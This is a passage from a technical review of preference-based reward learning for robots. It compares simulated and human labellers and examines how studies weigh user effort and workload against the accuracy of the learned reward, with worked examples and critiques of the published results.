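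Human answers didn't always give worse results than the oracle's. On Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, they gave clearly better results, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, which helped the program learn a skill that was hard to discover from the game's own score. In Qbert, however, the program never got past the first level with human answers, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

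These ratios are rough. Each human result comes from a single training run, while the oracle results are averages of three or five runs. One of the researchers answered the queries for two of the robot tasks. Contractors worked at uneven speeds, so some of their answers were bunched together in one stage of training. This bunching came from how the researchers organized the work, so a better simulation of human judgement wouldn't predict it.

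Luu and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2026 with scripted labels, their term for answers from an oracle. Their robots learned from existing recordings, so the table also shows results with every reward set to zero. The first three rows are normalized scores, and the next four are success rates in percent. The average for zero reward is calculated from the rows above it.

| Task | Zero reward | Scripted labels | Human labels |
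|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, recordings that include expert runs | 53.6 | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| Walker, recordings from early training | 19.4 | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Walker, recordings that include expert runs | 100.7 | 108.1 | 90.8 |
| Open a door | 59.6 | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Open a drawer | 61.0 | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Slide a plate | 38.4 | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| Sweep a puck into a hole | 46.6 | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Average | 54.2 | 78.6 | 75.5 |

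The average scores with scripted and human labels are only about 3 points apart, but the difference is large on one task. On the walker task with expert recordings, the score fell from 108.1 with scripted labels to 90.8 with human labels, which is lower than the 100.7 the robot reached with no reward information. The two walker tasks account for the entire drop in the average, and human labels did very slightly better overall on the other five tasks.

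The spread of scores across five training runs is too small to explain the 17-point drop, so the labels probably caused it. With about ten labelled pairs, one unusual answer is a tenth of the data, and the method copies it to many other pairs. This risk could show up in a simulation with the mistaken user, but not in one with an oracle.

The published comparison also contains small errors. It gives the same scripted result, 57.6 ± 5.4, for the plate and the puck, but the paper's main results give ± 7.4 for the puck. The human results for the plate and the puck both have a spread of ± 11.3, which may be another copying error. The text mentions six data sets, but the table has seven. These errors probably don't affect the overall comparison, because the scripted means match the main results and both averages are correct for the seven rows.

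The comparison also leaves out a hopper task on which scripted labels didn't work for any of the methods, even in large numbers. Luu and colleagues used human labels for that task in their main experiments, and their method scored 91.1. If people were simply a noisier version of the oracle, their labels should have worked worse than the scripted ones. Perhaps people favour behaviour that is easier for a robot to learn from, as they did with Ant.

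*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* reports only a small gap between simulated and human ratings for its new method, R4, which is surprising given how differently people rated. The simulated user followed fixed thresholds, and the researchers balanced its data so every class had the same number of clips. Participants could choose how many classes to have and used between 4 and 12, sometimes with only one clip in a class. They also often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns. Each person gave 100 ratings per task, so odd individual ratings probably mattered less than they would have with ten.

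#### Is the ranking right?

So far, the ranking of methods has been more consistent between simulated users and people. In the same rating study, R4 did better than an older method, RbRL, with simulated ratings on all three tasks in the comparable experiments and with human ratings on both tasks that participants rated (p < 0.006). A plausible reason R4 also did better with human ratings is that people's uneven use of the scale should hurt RbRL more. RbRL needs fixed boundaries between classes and gets worse when the number of classes is far from ideal, while R4 uses only the order of the classes.

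A ranking of methods is less reliable when human mistakes affect the leading method more than its rival. This could easily happen to a method that learns from ten answers, because it has few others to offset a bad one. Luu and colleagues tested only their own method with both simulated and human labels, so their comparison can't show whether it would still beat its rivals if all the methods used human labels.

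In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, An, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared their method with two baselines. They trained robots on 100 to 500 human answers per task, then repeated the experiment with scripted labels. Their method had the best average both times. One baseline did about as well with scripted labels as with human answers, but the other did much worse with scripted labels.

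The baseline whose scores fell used the same kind of reward model as the one whose scores didn't, but a different algorithm to train the robot on the learned reward. A change in labels can therefore do little damage until a later stage of training, and a measure of how well the reward model predicts answers might miss that damage. With human labels, the weaker baseline beat the stronger one on some tasks, such as hopping with expert recordings (89.2 against 67.8). Someone who had tested only with scripted labels might have dismissed the weaker baseline too soon.

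The third study in Hirota and colleagues' work on comparative language tested active querying, in which the learner chooses what to ask about next. Active querying performed better in simulation, but its advantage with ten people wasn't statistically significant, which neither confirms nor contradicts the simulated ranking. Even if all ten people used both versions, the study would have 80% power only for a difference of about one standard deviation. Detecting half that difference with the same power would take about 33 people.

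Christiano and colleagues also tried active querying, choosing pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed. This sometimes did worse than choosing pairs at random, even with an oracle. Because the advantage of active querying varies this much between simulated tasks, it needs to be tested with people on the task that matters.

#### Is the gain the right size?

Simulations are least reliable for estimating the size of a gain, because a gain is the difference between two scores and errors in either score affect it. In the study by An and colleagues, one baseline scored lower with scripted labels than with human labels, while the new method scored about the same, so the simulation exaggerated the new method's advantage over that baseline. In Luu and colleagues' results, scripted labels raised the average score by 24.5 points compared with zero reward, and human labels raised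 it by 21.3, or 87% of the simulated gain. On the walker task with expert recordings, however, scripted labels produced a gain of 7 points and human labels produced a loss of 10.

In the October 2026 paper by Merker and colleagues, simulated explanations helped most early in a session, before accuracy declined. The human study found a clear benefit after 10 queries per task, which matches the early benefit in simulation, but its sessions were too short to test the decline.

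The simulated curve also depends on how users respond to an explanation. A simulated user can switch all its attention to the named feature, but some of the real participants wanted to keep balancing all four. From their answers, the robot would learn less about the named feature at first but would keep learning how it compares with the other three. Both the early gain and the later decline could therefore be smaller with people. A study with 30 queries per task could test this by calculating normalized reward after each answer.

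### Human tests that rely on the simulator

A test with people isn't independent of the simulation if the participants are shown the scores that the simulated user bases its answers on. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) displayed each clip's score to help labellers with close calls, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed some participants the total reward of each path. In both cases, a participant could answer by comparing two numbers without forming an opinion of the behaviour. Good results would then show that people can and will use the numbers, but would be little evidence of how they would answer without them.

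Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues deliberately tested how displaying a score influences people's answers. Using such answers as evidence that a method works with ordinary human feedback is a problem, because the people who most need reward learning have no score to display. If they had a true reward function, they wouldn't need to teach the robot.

Instructions can have a similar but milder effect. An and colleagues gave labellers a list of desirable behaviours, such as keeping the hopping robot balanced, and Christiano and colleagues described each task in a sentence or two. Researchers who assign the objective have to give some instruction, but its wording can change the result, as the request for an upright robot did. They should print the instructions next to the comparison with simulated users.

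The scoring can favour simulated users too. Most of these studies score the trained robot with the original reward function, so human labels are penalised wherever they differ from it. When someone rates two clips with similar returns differently, she may have made a mistake, or she may dislike something that the reward function doesn't measure. Repeating the query helps to distinguish a mistake from a real preference. If the preference is real, participants' ratings of the final behaviour would be a fairer measure than the original reward.

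### Language models as simulated users

A language model can act as a simulated user without a reward function. Researchers describe a person and a task, show the model two options, and ask which one the person would prefer. Models that also process images or video can judge clips directly. Language models can also produce typed comments, which a formula such as Bradley-Terry can't.

This flexibility makes it harder to know what kind of user a language model is simulating. An oracle has known weights, and researchers can set a noisy simulated user's error rate exactly, but a language model's answers depend on its training and the wording of the prompt. Luu and colleagues say that rewards from models that process images and text are often noisy and inconsistent, and that methods which ask such models for preferences depend on carefully written prompts. Researchers therefore have reason to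 test several wordings and to check whether swapping the order of the options changes the answer.

Luu and colleagues' own video model copies existing labels instead of generating new ones. When they checked the copies against an oracle, 90% to 99% were correct on six tasks, but only 67% were correct on the puck task. This check measures how well the model extends an oracle's answers. To run the corresponding test for people, researchers would copy labels from some of a participant's answers and compare the copies with that participant's remaining answers.

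Even when human answers are available for comparison, how often a simulated user agrees with a person is a misleading measure of how faithfully it imitates her. Suppose a person picks the option she prefers 80% of the time. A simulated user that always picks that option agrees with her 80% of the time. A perfect imitation, which makes the same kinds of mistakes at the same rate but independently, agrees with her only 68% of the time, as often as she agrees with herself on repeated queries. Choosing the model with the highest agreement would therefore favour the one that is too consistent.

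A simulation with the overly consistent user could underestimate the number of queries needed by a factor of three or more. An answer to a yes-or-no question that is right 80% of the time provides about 0.28 bits of information, compared with 1 bit from an answer that is always right. A better test of fidelity compares how often the person and the model reverse their answers on clear and close pairs, how often they answer "equal", and whether these rates change late in a session.

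Language models can fill in a NASA-TLX form too, but their scores don't measure workload, because a model hasn't watched 40 pairs of videos or waited for the next query as a participant would. At best, the scores predict what people would report, and researchers would have to collect human scores to check the prediction. Until then, a language model might help find confusing wording in a questionnaire, but it can't replace participants in a study of effort.

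### From a pilot to a prediction

Simulations are more useful when researchers fit them to a few real people first, then test the prediction on others.

In the pilot, about six people answer the kinds of query that the main study will use, with an assigned objective so that the true reward is known. The queries should include obvious pairs, close pairs and repeats with the sides swapped, and participants should be able to answer "equal" or skip. The software logs every answer and its timing. Participants shouldn't see scores or take part in the main study.

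**Fit the errors.** The noisy and mistaken users can be combined into one model. If someone gives the opposite of her intended answer with probability $\epsilon$, the chance that she picks the better option is

$$P(\text{better}) = \epsilon + (1 - 2\epsilon)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward. Suppose pilot participants are right about 95% of obvious pairs and 68% of pairs with a difference of 0.1. For obvious pairs the fraction is close to 1, so $\epsilon$ is about 0.05. For the close pairs, 0.68 = 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.70, so the fraction is 0.70 and $\beta$ is about 8.5.

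These estimates will be imprecise. If the 95% comes from 57 correct answers out of 60, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 1% to 14%, before allowing for differences between people. The simulation should cover a range of values and give each simulated user different settings. The researchers should also fit the model to some of the answers and check it on the rest. If it predicts those poorly, people may be judging by something other than total reward, in which case adding more random noise won't fix the problem.

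Before the main study, the researchers write down their predictions for each method's level, the ranking of the methods and the size of the gain, each with a range. They can get these ranges by simulating the whole study many times with the planned number of participants. If one method beats another in only 60% of simulated studies with 12 people, the researchers need more participants or a less ambitious claim. At least one set of simulations should use a different model of user choice from the one the learner assumes.

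The main study uses the same tasks, query budgets and accuracy measures as the simulation so that the results can be compared, and the paper reports the three predictions separately. It can also report how many simulated answers one human answer was worth. Suppose an oracle needs 20 queries to reach the target and a human answer is worth 0.6 of an oracle's. People would then need about 33 queries. At 19 seconds each, as in the vibration study, that would take a little over 10 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for 20 queries. Researchers still have to measure workload from the participants' own ratings.

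## Setting effort against the accuracy of the learned reward

A curve of accuracy against effort covers a whole session, whereas a single pair of values, such as a normalized reward of 0.90 after 10 queries, describes one moment in a session that could have ended earlier or later.

### Drawing and summarizing the curve

Accuracy goes on the vertical axis, ideally as normalized reward over several unseen scenes, and effort on the horizontal axis. Researchers who log the time of every answer can draw two curves per method from the same data, one against queries and one against minutes. The minutes should include practice and waiting, so the second curve starts at the time set-up ends, not at zero.

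In this invented example, each query takes 30 seconds with method A and 15 seconds with method B, including any waiting. Set-up takes the same time with both, so the table omits it.

| Queries | A: seconds | A: normalized reward | B: seconds | B: normalized reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 150 | 0.80 | 75 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 300 | 0.90 | 150 | 0.83 |
| 15 | 450 | 0.94 | 225 | 0.90 |
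| 20 | 600 | 0.95 | 300 | 0.93 |

Three summaries of the curves all favour A when effort is measured in queries and B when it is measured in seconds. The first is the effort needed to reach a target accuracy. To reach 0.90, A needs 10 queries and B needs 15, but A takes 300 seconds and B takes 225. The second is accuracy at a fixed effort. A leads after 10 queries (0.90 against 0.83), while B leads after 150 seconds (0.83 against 0.80). The third is the average accuracy over the session, which is the area under the curve divided by its width. Over 20 queries this is 0.84 for A and 0.79 for B, and over 300 seconds it is 0.75 for A and 0.79 for B.

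The effort needed to reach a target accuracy is the easiest summary to explain to a user, but some participants may never reach the target. If 3 of 12 people never reach 0.90, averaging the other nine makes the method look faster than it is. A better summary is the median for all twelve, counting those three as longer than the session, along with the number who never reached the target. A noisy accuracy curve can also cross the target by chance, so the study might require accuracy to stay above it for three queries in a row.

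Accuracy at a fixed effort depends on the budget, as the comparison of matched budgets showed, and the area under the curve depends on where the curve ends. If both methods level off at 0.95 and the researchers extend the session from 20 to 100 queries, the gap in average accuracy shrinks from more than 0.05 to about 0.01, even though the results for the first 20 queries are the same.

Workload is harder to plot because one NASA-TLX score per condition gives only one point per method. With mean raw TLX on the horizontal axis and final accuracy on the vertical axis, the explanations in the October study by Merker and colleagues would move the point up and to the left, showing higher accuracy and lower workload. To get a curve, researchers could give the questionnaire after successive blocks of queries, or assign separate groups to sessions of different lengths. Using separate groups avoids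 repeating the questionnaire but requires many more people.

### Diminishing returns

A's first five queries raise normalized reward by 0.30 and its last five by 0.01. The gain per minute of the person's time falls from 0.12 to 0.004. Learning curves often flatten like this because the first answers rule out large groups of possible feature weights, while later ones distinguish between weights that are already similar. Once the estimate is close enough, the planner may return the same path whatever the next answer is.

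Early mistakes also do more harm, since the learner uses each answer to choose the next query. Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks, using 100 random reward functions. Information gain learned faster on all four. It also led to fewer wrong answers, especially in early queries, which the researchers think contributed to its speed.

Comparisons should therefore show the start of the curve, even if both methods end up equally accurate, because real users can stop whenever they like. Someone who loses patience with the robot after two and a half minutes never sees the accuracy either method would have reached after ten.

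### Subtracting the cost of a query

An algorithm can also take effort into account while it runs. In the same 2019 paper, Bıyık and colleagues proposed choosing the query with the highest value of

$$IG(Q) - c(Q)$$

where $IG(Q)$ is the information gain and $c(Q)$ is the cost of asking. The cost could represent the time an answer takes, the number of similar questions the person has already seen, or how hard the query is to interpret. The robot stops when even the best available query has a negative value.

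Suppose the best queries would provide 0.6, 0.35, 0.2 and 0.1 bits, and each costs 0.15.

| Query | Expected gain | Cost | Gain minus cost | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.65 |

The robot stops after the third query. It would still learn something from the fourth, but not enough to justify asking it. With a cost of 0.25 the robot would stop after two queries, and with a cost of 0.05 it would ask all four.

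This rule looks only one query ahead, so it might seem to miss a set of queries that are worthwhile only together. The proof rules this out with a property called submodularity, the formal version of diminishing returns. Several answers together can't provide more information than the sum of what each would provide if the robot asked it now. For any list of $k$ further queries with answers $q_1, \dots, q_k$,

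$$I(q_1,\dots,q_k; w) - \sum_{i=1}^{k} c(Q_i) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[I(q_i; w) - c(Q_i)\right]$$

where $I$ is the information that the answers give about the weights $w$. If every query is currently worth less than it costs, each term on the right is negative, so the whole list loses. If the best query is worth at least its cost, asking it doesn't lower the expected total, so the robot has no reason to stop.

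The argument holds only if each answer depends solely on the query and the person's weights, which isn't the case when someone is tired or repeats her last answer out of habit. The effort per query also mustn't fall during the session. If learning the interface raises the effort of the first query to 0.70, the rule stops before asking anything, because 0.60 − 0.70 is negative, even though the first three queries together would provide 1.15 bits for an effort of 1.00.

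Another gap is that the proof treats the remaining queries as a fixed list, while the robot chooses each one after receiving the previous answer. Suppose the coffee drinker cares about only one thing, either the laptop or her own space, and wants either a wide or a narrow margin around it. All four combinations are equally likely. Asking which she cares about provides 1 bit and costs 1.1. Asking about the margin around the laptop provides 0.5 bits, because she answers at random if she doesn't care about the laptop, and costs 0.6. The same goes for the margin around her. Each query costs 0.1 more than the information it provides, so under the rule the robot stops at once. But if the robot asks which she cares about and then asks about the margin around it, it gets 2 bits for a cost of 1.7.

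In simulations, the rule still stopped close to the best point on all four tasks. The larger difficulty is where the cost comes from. Bıyık and colleagues tried a constant cost $\epsilon$ and a second version that favours pairs of paths that differ mainly on one feature:

$$c(Q) = \epsilon - |\Psi_{\text{largest}}| + |\Psi_{\text{second}}|$$

Here $\Psi$ lists the differences between the two paths on each feature, and the formula uses the two largest. Its weakness is that it gives the same value, $\epsilon - 0.1$, to both coffee comparisons from the discussion of perceived ease. One pair differs by 0.1 on a single feature. The other differs by 0.7 on distance from the person and 0.8 on distance from the laptop, so she has to trade one against the other. Dividing the second-largest difference by the largest would distinguish the pairs, giving 0 for the first and 0.875 for the second.

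The researchers set $\epsilon$ with 100 simulated users. For each one, they found the value that would have ended the session once alignment had stayed within a band of 0.02 for three queries in a row. They averaged these values and tested the result on 100 new simulated users. So $\epsilon$ is tuned to stop the session when the learning curve flattens, and doesn't account for how much users mind answering. Their user study didn't test the stopping rule, since every participant answered 15 queries from each method.

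### Choosing among kinds of input

Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, in *INQUIRE* (2022), extended the idea to a robot that can ask for a demonstration, a correction, a choice between two paths, or a yes-or-no verdict on one path. The robot finds the most informative query of each kind, then picks the kind with the highest value of

$$\frac{IG(Q_i)}{\log \lambda_i}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the cost of that kind of input. The researchers set the costs at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a choice and 5 for a verdict. They present these numbers as an example and did not ask users for them. Demonstrations have the highest cost even in the lunar lander task, one of the four in *INQUIRE*, although people in Koppol and colleagues' study found them easy to use there.

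The logarithm also makes the choice depend on the unit of cost. Suppose a demonstration would provide 1.6 bits and a verdict 0.9. With costs of 20 and 5, the values are 0.53 and 0.56, so the robot asks for a verdict. If those costs were in minutes, converting them to seconds would give 1,200 and 300. The values would then be 0.23 and 0.16, and the robot would ask for a demonstration. Another problem is that a cost of 1 would mean dividing by zero. Dividing by the cost itself avoids both problems, though it penalizes demonstrations much more heavily.

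When Fitzgerald and colleagues assumed that all inputs took equal effort, the robot usually asked for one demonstration and then switched to choices. When they counted some inputs as more effort than others, it asked for more verdicts. On average across the tasks, it learned more accurately over 20 queries than robots restricted to one kind of input and a robot that always began with three demonstrations. Its advantage was clearest when every query started from the same situation, where a second demonstration would mostly repeat the first. It also had the best average result when the researchers plotted error against total effort.

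Such a plot needs a common end point, because 20 verdicts add up to an effort of 100 and 20 demonstrations to 400. The assigned effort values also affect the result twice, because the robot used them to choose its queries and the researchers used them to score the robot.

The simulated teacher always gave the best answer it could find. Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that a mistaken demonstration may still be good enough, whereas a mistaken verdict can mean the opposite of what the person intended. Human error could therefore do most damage to verdicts, the low-effort input that the robot favours when it takes effort into account. They left user studies to future work, as did Callaghan's (2023) master's thesis, *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, which includes the *INQUIRE* experiments.

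The thesis does include a study of a related learner that chose among the same four inputs by information gain alone. Eleven people taught it to land a simulated spacecraft and to arrange toppings on a pizza, with ten inputs per session. Callaghan measured how closely the learned behaviour matched a demonstration each participant had given beforehand, but reported no workload scores.

Optimizing new spacecraft paths would have taken minutes per query, so participants saw paths from a stored set of 2,200. One of the two versions of the learner got worse at landing as the session went on, and performance declined similarly in simulations with the stored set. Using the stored set spared participants a long wait here but probably reduced accuracy. Counting the ten inputs per session would not reveal the time saved or why accuracy fell.

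### Estimating the cost from people's answers

Banerjee and colleagues used workload ratings to set the penalty for asking a question. Their feeding robot has six ways to pick up a piece of food with a fork, and it can ask the person which one to use. It learns which action works rather than a person's reward function, but like a reward-learning system, it must decide whether an answer is worth the interruption.

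The online study described earlier gave them 4,272 pairs of queries and workload ratings from people without mobility limitations, and 705 from the smaller group of people with mobility limitations and occupational therapists. The workload score counts mental demand and effort at 40% each and time pressure at 20%. A linear model then predicts the score from the person's starting workload and the recent queries:

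$$WL_t = \gamma\, WL_0 + \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \mathbf{w}_i^{\top}\mathbf{x}_{t-i} + w_0$$

Each $\mathbf{x}$ describes one ten-second step by the query's difficulty, the type of answer, and whatever else the person was doing. $H$ is the number of steps the model uses. The researchers fitted the remaining parameters to the ratings.

For people without limitations, the chosen model's typical error was about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for a baseline that always predicted the same average. The model is clearly better than the baseline, but its error is too large for it to reliably predict one person's next answer.

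The robot decides whether to ask the user by comparing a cautious estimate for its best action with an optimistic estimate for the runner-up. Suppose it estimates that the best action will succeed 60% of the time, give or take 15 points, and the runner-up 50%, give or take 20. The runner-up's success rate might then be as high as 70% and the best action's as low as 45%, a gap of 25 points, or 0.25. The robot asks when this gap exceeds the user's predicted workload multiplied by a scaling factor. With a factor of 0.5, it would ask a user whose predicted workload is 0.4 (a threshold of 0.20) but not one whose predicted workload is 0.6 (a threshold of 0.30).

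Nineteen people tried the real robot, 18 without mobility limitations and one with multiple sclerosis. They compared this method with one that never asked questions and one that always did, in a balanced order. Each plate held a piece of banana, carrot and cantaloupe. Participants answered the robot by voice and rated their workload before and after each method.

| Measure | Never asks | Asks selectively | Always asks |
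|---|---|---|---|
| Average success per attempt | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Pieces picked up, out of 3 | 2.00 | 2.53 | 2.68 |
| Queries per plate | 0 | 1.74 | 3 |
| Mental workload afterwards (1 to 5) | 1.24 | 2.26 | 3.03 |
| Rise in workload score (0 to 1) | −0.02 | 0.21 | 0.39 |

Selective asking led to more success than never asking and less workload than always asking, and these differences were statistically significant. But the researchers tested only comparisons they expected to favor their method. They report no test of whether selective asking was less successful than always asking or more demanding than never asking.

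A robot that asks about some foods will probably fall between the two extremes, however it chooses which foods to ask about. In most trials, the selective robot asked about the banana, which the silent robot struggled with, and picked up the other pieces without asking. This is encouraging, but comparing it with a robot that asked equally often at random moments would show how much the timing helped. The simulations included a method that asked at random, less often as the meal went on, but the human study did not.

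Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that NASA-TLX answers are noisy, and that without ratings between queries the model sometimes gives unintuitive predictions. The robot study used only one kind of query. The participant with multiple sclerosis gave low workload ratings to every method, perhaps because the answers were easy to give or because asking for help was already part of daily life. The model also used a starting workload of 0.5 for everyone, although participants had rated how they felt before each method.

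### The missing exchange rate

To choose between these three robots, someone has to decide how much workload a successful bite is worth. Banerjee and colleagues score a method as $w$ times its average success minus $(1-w)$ times the rise in workload, where $w$ is the weight on success. This table applies their formula to the averages from the human study:

| Weight on success | Never asks | Asks selectively | Always asks |
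|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.49 |

Selective asking is best only for weights between about 0.43 and 0.49. At 0.70, the weight in the paper's main simulation results, always asking is better. In those simulations, the two methods practically tied under the workload model for people without limitations (0.593 for selective asking and 0.591 for always asking).

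How success is measured matters as much as the weight. If success means the share of pieces that the robot eventually picked up, selective asking is best for weights between about 0.57 and 0.78, which includes 0.70. People who differ in how much they dislike dropped food and interruptions could reasonably want different robots, but the study didn't ask participants for their own weights.

The stopping rule also needs an exchange rate between time and information. Equating a 30-second query with 0.15 bits values one bit at 200 seconds of the user's time. No study described here gives a reason to prefer that rate to 100 seconds or 1,000. The value of a bit to the user also varies. An answer that stops the arm from passing over the laptop might provide the same amount of information about the weights as one that leaves the path unchanged.

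Valuing queries by the expected rise in normalized reward would at least measure something the user can see. The robot could tell her that ten more questions should raise the share of trips she is happy with from 18 in 20 to 19 in 20, and let her decide whether to answer them. This takes more computation, because the robot must work out how each possible answer would change its behaviour, and the estimate is only as accurate as its model of the person.

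Time and workload are no easier to convert. Christiano and colleagues could price five hours of labelling at the minimum wage because they were paying contractors, but people who teach their own robots aren't paid for it. NASA-TLX scores may already reflect some of the time spent, so adding minutes to them could count the same burden twice.

A study could estimate how much effort people would trade for accuracy by asking them to choose between packages of the two. One package might be 5 minutes of teaching and a robot that needs correcting on one trip in five, and the other 10 minutes of teaching and a robot that needs correcting on one trip in twenty. With enough choices, researchers could fit a weight for each person using the same Bradley-Terry model they use for paths. People should probably try both packages first, since few can predict how 10 minutes of queries will feel.

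Without such data, it seems best to report effort and accuracy separately and drop a method only if another matches or beats it on both. A paper that combines them should give the range of weights for which each method scores best, as in the feeding example. Fixing a target accuracy and minimizing effort avoids an explicit weight, but choosing the target still requires a judgement about how much accuracy is worth.

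### When accuracy and ease go together

When the only decision is how many more queries to ask, reducing user effort often reduces accuracy. A different method can reduce effort and improve accuracy, because people answer easy questions more reliably. If the robot's model gives both answers equal probability beforehand, an answer that is right 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits of information, while one that is right 70% of the time provides 0.12, so one easy question can provide more information than four difficult ones.

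In the 2019 user study by Bıyık and colleagues, the easier questions also led to behaviour that participants preferred. The explanations in the October coffee study likewise raised accuracy and lowered workload. By contrast, Wilde and colleagues' slider improved predictions but was slightly harder to use than buttons.

An "About Equal" button may help both by preventing wrong answers and by providing useful information. In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, it consistently reduced wrong answers and sped up learning. To find out why, the researchers reran the simulations and discarded every "About Equal" answer. Learning got worse on three of the four tasks and hardly changed on the fourth, so the answers themselves were useful.

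A more accurate learned reward can also reduce users' effort after the teaching is over. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023), students searched 40 sites in a virtual town for gunmen. At each site, the system recommended whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending it took about 15 seconds, and going in without it risked losing health. The system used each student's choices to follow or reject its advice to estimate how much they valued health relative to saving time. This learning required no extra queries, although the students rated their trust after every site.

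Each participant worked with three versions. One assumed that the person had the same weights as it did. Another learned the person's weights but kept basing its recommendations on its own. The adaptive version learned the person's weights and based its recommendations on them. After each mission, participants completed a five-item NASA-TLX that omitted physical demand.

| Experiment and measure | No learning | Learns but keeps its own weights | Learns and adapts |
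|---|---|---|---|
| Informed prior, 30 people: workload | 36.9 | 34.5 | 39.0 |
| Informed prior, 30 people: advice followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Uninformed prior, 24 people: workload | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Uninformed prior, 24 people: advice followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |

In the experiment with an uninformed prior, workload differed significantly between the versions (p < 0.001). The paper gives the F statistic as 10872, presumably a misprint for 10.872, which would fit the p-value. Participants were less frustrated with the adaptive version than with either of the others (p = 0.017 and 0.032) and thought they had performed better with it, but their actual performance did not differ significantly.

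With an informed prior, based on earlier data from similar students, workload did not differ significantly (p = 0.089). Participants followed nearly all the advice from every version, so the adaptive version had little to correct. They were less willing to rely on the adaptive version than on the one that didn't learn (p = 0.012). Bhat and colleagues suggest this may be because its changes made it harder to predict.

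The two experiments used different people, and advice from the versions that kept their own weights was much less popular in the second. Their fixed weights may therefore have differed too, in which case the prior wasn't the only change. The safer reading is that learning a person's values reduces frustration when the robot would otherwise keep giving advice that person disagrees with.

Effort during use can change how much teaching is worthwhile. Suppose the coffee robot needs a 30-second correction on one trip in five after 5 minutes of teaching, and on one trip in twenty after 10 minutes. The extra 5 minutes of teaching save an average of 4.5 seconds of correction per trip, so it takes about 67 trips to recover the added teaching time. A study could check such an estimate by letting participants use the trained robot for a while, counting their corrections and giving the NASA-TLX again.
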